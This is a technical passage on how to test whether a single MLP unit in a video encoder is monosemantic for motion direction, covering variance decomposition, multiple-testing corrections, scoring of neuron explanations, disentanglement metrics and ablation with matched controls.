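An SAE can also produce clean-looking direction features from a layer that has none. Suppose a layer stores direction as just two numbers, cos θ and sin θ. The table shows how well three dictionaries with evenly spaced directions could reconstruct those two numbers.

| Features in the dictionary | Active at once | Variance explained | Range of directions that activates each feature |
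|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 100% | 180° |
| 8 | 1 | 95% | 45° |
| 64 | 1 | 99.9% | 5.6° |

The layer is the same in all three rows, so the SAE's settings alone determine how narrowly the features are tuned. With eight features, each would respond to exactly one of the eight directions in the rolling-ball clips and look like a perfect detector. This happens because SAEs are designed for features that are usually absent, whereas a moving object always has some speed and direction.

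Training SAEs of several sizes on the same layer would help to show this. If each direction feature covers an ever narrower range of directions as the dictionary grows, the encoder probably represents direction as a continuous quantity, which the SAE is dividing into pieces.

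## How to test one MLP unit

Suppose someone claims that one MLP unit in layer 8 of V-JEPA 2 Large is monosemantic for motion direction. No published study of a video encoder appears to have tested such a claim from start to finish. The procedure in the table combines checks already used on image networks, language models and small synthetic networks. Steps 1 to 6 test what the unit responds to, and step 7 tests whether the encoder uses the unit.

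| Step | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|
| 1. State the feature, the token to read and the set of clips | None yet, but without this step no later result could refute the claim |
| 2. Make clips that cross direction with speed, position, size and texture | The preferred direction changes with any of the other properties |
| 3. Divide the unit's variance among these properties | Direction explains less than a share fixed in advance |
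| 4. Inspect clips from the whole range of activations | Many moderate responses come from clips without the preferred direction |
| 5. Compare the unit with randomly rotated axes | The best rotated axes do just as well |
| 6. Repeat the test on natural video | The unit also responds to things that don't move in its preferred direction |
| 7. Ablate and steer the unit, with matched controls | Control units change the reading of direction just as much |

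The first step takes care because "moving right" is ambiguous in ordinary video. When a camera pans left, a parked car drifts right across the frame, so the claim has to specify whether that counts as moving right. It also has to name a token, such as the one at the ball's centre halfway through the clip. It needn't specify the shape of the tuning curve, because a unit that follows a cosine and a unit that responds to one narrow range of directions can both depend on direction alone.

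### Dividing up the variance

In a fully crossed design, every value of one property occurs equally often with every combination of the others. Crossing eight directions, seven speeds, nine positions, three sizes and four textures would take 6,048 clips, about 15 times as many as the rolling-ball set has. Position has to be defined by something all directions can share, such as the midpoint of the path. The clips with matched starting points and end points described earlier would still be needed.

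The share of variance that belongs to direction is then

share of direction = variance of the average activations for each direction / variance of all activations

The shares for the other properties have the same form. Two properties can also have an interaction, which means that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. A made-up unit with two directions and two speeds shows the arithmetic:

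| | Slow | Fast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The four activations have a variance of 6. The averages for the two directions, 5 and 1, have a variance of 4, and the averages for the two speeds, 2 and 4, have a variance of 1. The remaining 1 is the interaction, which arises because speed changes the activation only when the ball moves right. Direction therefore accounts for 67 percent of the variance, while speed and the interaction each account for 17 percent.

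Now take an invented unit measured on the full set of clips. Size and texture have no effect on it.

| Source | Share of all variance | Share of explainable variance |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | 35% | 44% |
| Speed | 20% | 25% |
| Position | 10% | 12% |
| Direction by speed | 15% | 19% |
| Noise | 20% | – |

A fit to direction alone gives an R² of 0.35, but the direction tuning curve would still look very clean. Each of its eight points is an average over 756 clips, across which the effects of speed and position cancel out. If the curve is a cosine, noise would typically move a point by only about 1 percent of the curve's height. Someone who saw only this curve might call the unit a direction neuron, although direction accounts for less than half of the variance that the listed properties can explain.

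"Velocity neuron" would be a better label for this unit, because direction, speed and their interaction together account for 70 of the 80 percentage points of explainable variance, or 88 percent. The same measurements can therefore refute one claim about a unit and largely support another.

Dividing by the explainable variance is also generous. In neuroscience, it makes sense to set noise aside because a cell responds differently each time it receives the same stimulus, but a frozen encoder's activation for a given clip never changes. Its "noise" must come from something that differs between clips, such as a shadow or an interaction that the analysis left out. For an encoder, 35 percent is the fairer figure, unless the researchers can show that the rest comes from something trivial.

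### Where to set the threshold

A reasonable threshold for claiming that a unit is monosemantic would be 90 percent of the variance, though the exact cutoff is arbitrary because units just above and below it barely differ.

A threshold also means little unless the set of clips is specified. Suppose a unit's activation is cos θ + 0.25r, where θ is direction and r is speed. With speeds from 1 to 7 metres per second, direction explains 67 percent of the activation's variance. With speeds from 3 to 5, it explains 92 percent, so the unit passes only because speed varies less. If every ball had the same speed, direction would explain all of the variance.

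*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on statistical errors in the field, argues that the right choice in such cases depends on the purpose of the research. Researchers can choose the question, the permitted explanations and the measure of error, but they should report these choices so readers can treat them as assumptions. For a single unit, that means publishing all the variance shares along with the verdict.

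The random-rotation control sets each layer's threshold at the largest direction share among the rotated axes. The best axis and the best unit are each chosen from 4,096 candidates, so chance helps both equally. In the earlier example, where direction explains 20 percent of the layer's variance, the best random mixture reached an R² of about 0.7, so a threshold of 0.5 would have been too low.

If the rotated axes do as well as the unit, the unit isn't special, but it may still be monosemantic. For example, if a layer's activations varied only with direction of motion, every axis would pass the test.

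### Six million fits in one layer

Choosing the unit and the token in advance also avoids a multiple-testing problem. Joseph and colleagues fitted every unit at every token position, which is 4,096 × 1,568 = 6,422,528 fits per layer if the MLP has its default width.

Suppose each fit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing when the unit isn't tuned. If the positions were independent, an untuned unit would pass at one or more of them with probability

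1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶⁸ = 0.79

About 3,240 of the 4,096 units would then seem tuned somewhere even if none were. Neighbouring tokens usually have similar activations, so the true probability that an untuned unit seems tuned somewhere is lower, but it could still be far above 1 in 1,000.

With 392 clips and two coefficients for direction, an ordinary fit to pure noise exceeds an R² of about 0.035 once in 1,000 tries. The best of 6.4 million such fits would reach only about 0.08. Chance could therefore make many units look weakly tuned, but it couldn't produce an R² of 0.5.

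One remedy is to shuffle the direction labels and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for each unit's best position. In a crossed design, the labels should be shuffled only among clips with the same speed, position, size and texture. All tokens in a clip have to get the same shuffled label, so that the shuffle preserves the similarity between neighbouring tokens.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that the smallest possible p-value with B shuffles is 1/(B + 1). Twenty shuffles can therefore give a p-value below 0.05. Dividing 0.05 by 4,096 to correct for 4,096 tests would require at least 81,919 shuffles. Recording the highest score in the whole layer for each shuffle requires far fewer. If a unit's score without shuffling exceeds all 20 maxima, it is significant at the 5 percent level, even after accounting for the search across the layer.

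That method suits a claim about one unit. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and suits a count of the tuned units in a layer. It limits the expected share of false positives among the units that pass. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × (its rank)/m, and accepts every result up to that point. With p-values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.2, the limits are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so the first three pass. Only two would pass a fixed limit of 0.05/4. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) used the procedure when comparing groups of neurons with random groups. The paper's version assumes independent tests, but units in the same layer aren't independent.

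Another option is to fix the position, for example by always reading the token at the ball's centre. This cuts the number of fits per layer to 4,096. Researchers can reduce it to one by choosing the best unit and position on half of the clips and testing only that choice on the held-out half. Nearly identical clips should stay in the same half.

A newer test measures how selective a unit is for one property. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which studies models of tabular data, ranks neurons for each concept by how much information their activations carry about it. A neuron's surprisal for a concept is the negative logarithm of the share of neurons that rank at least as high. Its selectivity for that concept is this surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals for all concepts. If neurons and concepts have no special pairing, selectivity exceeds x with probability (1 − x)^(C−1),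 where C is the number of concepts.

Suppose a unit ranks in the top 0.1 percent for direction and exactly in the middle for speed, position, size and texture. Its surprisal is 6.9 for direction and 0.69 for each of the others, so its selectivity is 0.71 and the p-value is 0.007. This is weak evidence, because about 28 of 4,096 units would be at least this selective for direction by chance. The ranking also depends on the other units, so a unit can come first in a layer where no unit encodes direction well.

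These corrections don't account for what an untrained network can do. The "dead salmon" in the paper's title comes from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found regions in a dead fish that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper reports a similar result in which a probe on the activations of a language model with random weights predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than one might expect. A useful control is therefore to put a randomly initialised V-JEPA 2 through the same procedure. If its best unit did as well as the best unit in the trained encoder, the result would be little evidence of what training had produced.

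### Precision and recall of an explanation

Variance shares require known properties, which natural video usually lacks. Research on language models offers another approach, which treats a description of a neuron as a prediction about when it will be active. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, used two measures:

precision = (inputs that fit the description and activate the neuron) / (inputs that fit the description)

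recall = (inputs that fit the description and activate the neuron) / (inputs that activate the neuron)

Gale and colleagues used "precision" for the share of a unit's top images that show one class. That is closer to recall here, because this test uses the description to predict the unit's activation rather than the reverse.

Recall matters more than precision for a claim of monosemanticity. If a unit responds to both rightward motion and stripes, the label "rightward motion" can have perfect precision, because everything moving right activates the unit. Stripes that don't move right also activate it, which lowers only the recall. The F1-score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

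Huang and colleagues tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 under the method that produced them. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 generate words that fit each description and put them in sentences. To measure recall, they searched a large text collection for words that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered them. Average precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50 and F1 was 0.56. Random pairings of neurons and descriptions had an F1 of zero.

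The original scores did not predict this, and their correlation with F1 was −0.1. Each score came from only ten text samples, five with the neuron's strongest responses and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the description "2000 and 2001". Half of that description is wrong, but five random samples will almost never include "2001".

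*NeuronScope* (2026) scores a description of a polysemantic neuron by using it to predict activations on held-out data, then correlating the predictions with the real activations. For direction, the prediction can be the unit's average activation at each direction. The squared correlation then equals direction's share of the variance, apart from sampling error. The invented unit with a share of 35 percent would have a correlation of 0.59, which can make the effect of direction seem larger.

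### Which scores can detect a bad description

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 ways of scoring descriptions. The choice of score matters, for example, when clips show eight directions equally often and a unit is active for rightward motion and the two diagonals next to it.

| Description | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves straight right | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
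| Moves right, straight or diagonally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves in any direction | 0.38 | 1 | 0.38 |

Only the second description is correct. Precision gives a description that is too narrow the same score as the correct one, and recall does the same for a description that is too broad. IoU, the overlap measure from *Network Dissection*, gives both a lower score.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks. In the Missing Labels test, they deleted half of a concept's labels at random. In the Extra Labels test, they added the label to random other inputs until it was twice as common. A good score should fall in both tests. The table shows how often the score fell by at least 0.001, averaged over neurons in vision and language models. The last column comes from a separate test on neurons with known concepts. It measures how reliably the score ranks correct descriptions above incorrect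 ones, with a maximum of 1.

| Score | Labels missing | Labels added | Known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold. Besides correlation, AUPRC and F1, only IoU and cosine similarity passed both checks, and cosine similarity is sensitive to a neuron's average activation. The last row matters for the step that inspects the whole range of activations, because correlation was the best score on ordinary samples but became one of the worst when top responses made up half of the sample.

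Most failures occurred with rare concepts. When a concept was present in more than 10 percent of inputs, every score except recall passed the theoretical version of the Extra Labels test. Each direction makes up 12.5 percent of the crossed clips, so the choice of score matters less for them. The choice could change the result in natural video, where an object moving right may cover only a few tokens.

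Rare features also need more data. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived limits on how far a measured score can be from its true value. For IoU, the error is at most

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

with probability 1 − δ, where n is the number of inputs on which the unit is active, the concept is present, or both. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.043. If researchers choose the best of 1,000 candidate descriptions, δ has to be divided by 1,000, which raises the limit to 0.073. With n = 12, it is 0.39 even for a single description, too large to be useful.

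Yan and colleagues also repeat the search for a description on random resamples of the data and report a set of candidates rather than one. If "moving right" and "right of centre" both kept appearing in the set, the clips would not be enough to tell whether the unit responds to motion or position.

A sample of responses can't rule out a rare second meaning. If 300 randomly chosen tokens that activate a unit all show rightward motion, up to about 1 percent of all such tokens could still show something else. Researchers should sample separately from weak, medium and strong responses, since an unrelated feature may be common in only one of these ranges. A smooth nonlinearity such as GELU produces small activations for many inputs, so weak responses suggest a second meaning only if they follow some other property.

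### Disentanglement and completeness

Researchers who train networks to separate the factors that cause variation in their data have developed measures for whole layers. The best known come from Eastwood and Williams (2018). *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) describes disentanglement as the degree to which each unit captures at most one factor, and completeness as the degree to which each factor is captured by a single unit.

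Both start from a table R, in which R_ij is the importance of unit i for predicting factor j. Suppose there are L units and K factors. For disentanglement, each unit's importances are divided by their sum:

P_ij = R_ij / (sum of unit i's importances)

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij

D_i is 1 if unit i matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. For completeness, each factor's importances are divided by their sum:

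Q_ij = R_ij / (sum of factor j's importances)

C_j = 1 + Σ_i Q_ij log_L Q_ij

C_j is 1 if only one unit contributes to factor j and 0 if all units contribute equally. In both formulas, a term with zero importance counts as zero.

If we use the invented unit's variance shares as importances (35 for direction, 20 for speed, 10 for position, and 0 each for size and texture), its D is 0.39. If the list had left out size and texture, D would have been 0.10. Adding irrelevant factors to the list makes the same unit look purer, so values of D from studies with different lists aren't comparable. The formula also doesn't naturally account for the interaction between direction and speed.

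Completeness (C) measures how concentrated a quantity is in a few units. In a layer of 4,096 units, C for direction would be 0.92 if two units were equally important and 0.5 if 64 were, even if each of them were perfectly monosemantic, with a D of 1. A low C is therefore no evidence against a claim that a particular unit is monosemantic, but it would count against a claim that only one unit encodes direction.

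The method for finding R also affects which units look important. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) trained gradient-boosted decision trees to predict each factor from all units together. When two units carry the same information, such a model may rely mostly on one of them, which makes the other look unimportant. Variance shares avoid this problem because they are computed for each unit separately. The paper's overall disentanglement score is an average of D_i weighted by each unit's importance, so a single clean direction unit could have little effect on its layer's score.

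### Ablating and steering with matched controls

The final step can use pairs of crossed clips that differ only in direction. Researchers could take a unit's activation from a clip of a ball moving right and insert it at the matching token of a clip with the same ball moving left. If the encoder uses the unit as a direction signal, a fixed readout of direction from a later layer should shift towards rightward motion. A shift in the readout of speed or size would suggest the unit has some other role.

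Huang and colleagues used this kind of swap in language models. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer 2024. If a neuron stands for the year, then giving it the activation it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They found no task in which changing a single neuron had this effect. Groups of neurons picked using GPT-4's descriptions did about as well as random groups on most tasks. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the concept did much better. In the first layer, the top 20 percent of these accounted for 80 percent of the effect, but that was still hundreds of neurons.

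The swap keeps each activation within its normal range, but ablation may not. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats setting a unit to zero and setting it to its average as different doses. Suppose a unit's activation is 2 + cos θ. Setting it to zero lowers it by 3 for rightward motion and by 1 for leftward motion. Setting it to its average of 2 lowers it by 1 for rightward motion and raises it by 1 for leftward motion. Zeroing also removes a constant that later layers may rely on, so it can do damage unrelated to direction.

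Control units should have about the same variance and output vector length as the tested unit, but no direction tuning. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) give a good example of matching controls for groups of components in a language model. From 5,000 random groups, they kept the 16 that best matched the tested group in the damage caused by removal, the size of the change in the output, and depth in the network. With unmatched random controls, they could not have told whether the tested group was special or simply had a larger effect.

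### When removing the unit changes nothing

If ablating the unit has no measurable effect, there are at least three possible explanations. The rest of the encoder may not use the unit's output, other units may already carry the same signal, or later components may compensate once the unit is removed.

Gong and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small compensates for removed attention heads, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help the model complete this sentence with "Mary". Removing all three lowered the model's preference for the correct name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads took over. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each group alone.

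They also prove that no measurement of single components in the intact network can always identify such a backup. Suppose units a, b and c all have activation 1, and a readout of rightward motion equals a + b, capped at 1, so it ignores c. Removing any one unit, or changing it slightly, leaves the readout at 1. Removing a and b together lowers it to 0, while removing a and c has no effect.

They therefore remove a known component first and then measure how much the effect of removing each other component grows. In the example, the effect of removing b grows from 0 to 1, and the effect of removing c stays at 0. In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact network. When they first removed one of the matched control groups instead, the 94 percent fell to about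 40 percent.

These backups were attention heads, and compensation by MLP neurons may be harder to find. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports how removing single attention heads changed the contributions of neurons in the final MLP layer. In one case, the 1,000 neurons with the largest changes accounted for only about half of the total change, so a search for a single backup neuron would have missed most of it.

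In a population code, ablating one unit can give a negative result even without backups, because removing one of thousands of broadly tuned units barely changes the readout, as in the earlier calculation. Removing more units has a steadily larger effect, whereas with backups the effect may be small at first and then suddenly large. Ablating groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units with similar preferred directions, alongside matched control groups, would help distinguish these cases. If even the largest group has no more effect than its controls on any later readout, the encoder probably doesn't use those units for direction.

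A negative result for one unit refutes the claim that the encoder needs that unit. The unit may still be monosemantic, because two identical units can both respond only to rightward motion even though the encoder needs only one of them.
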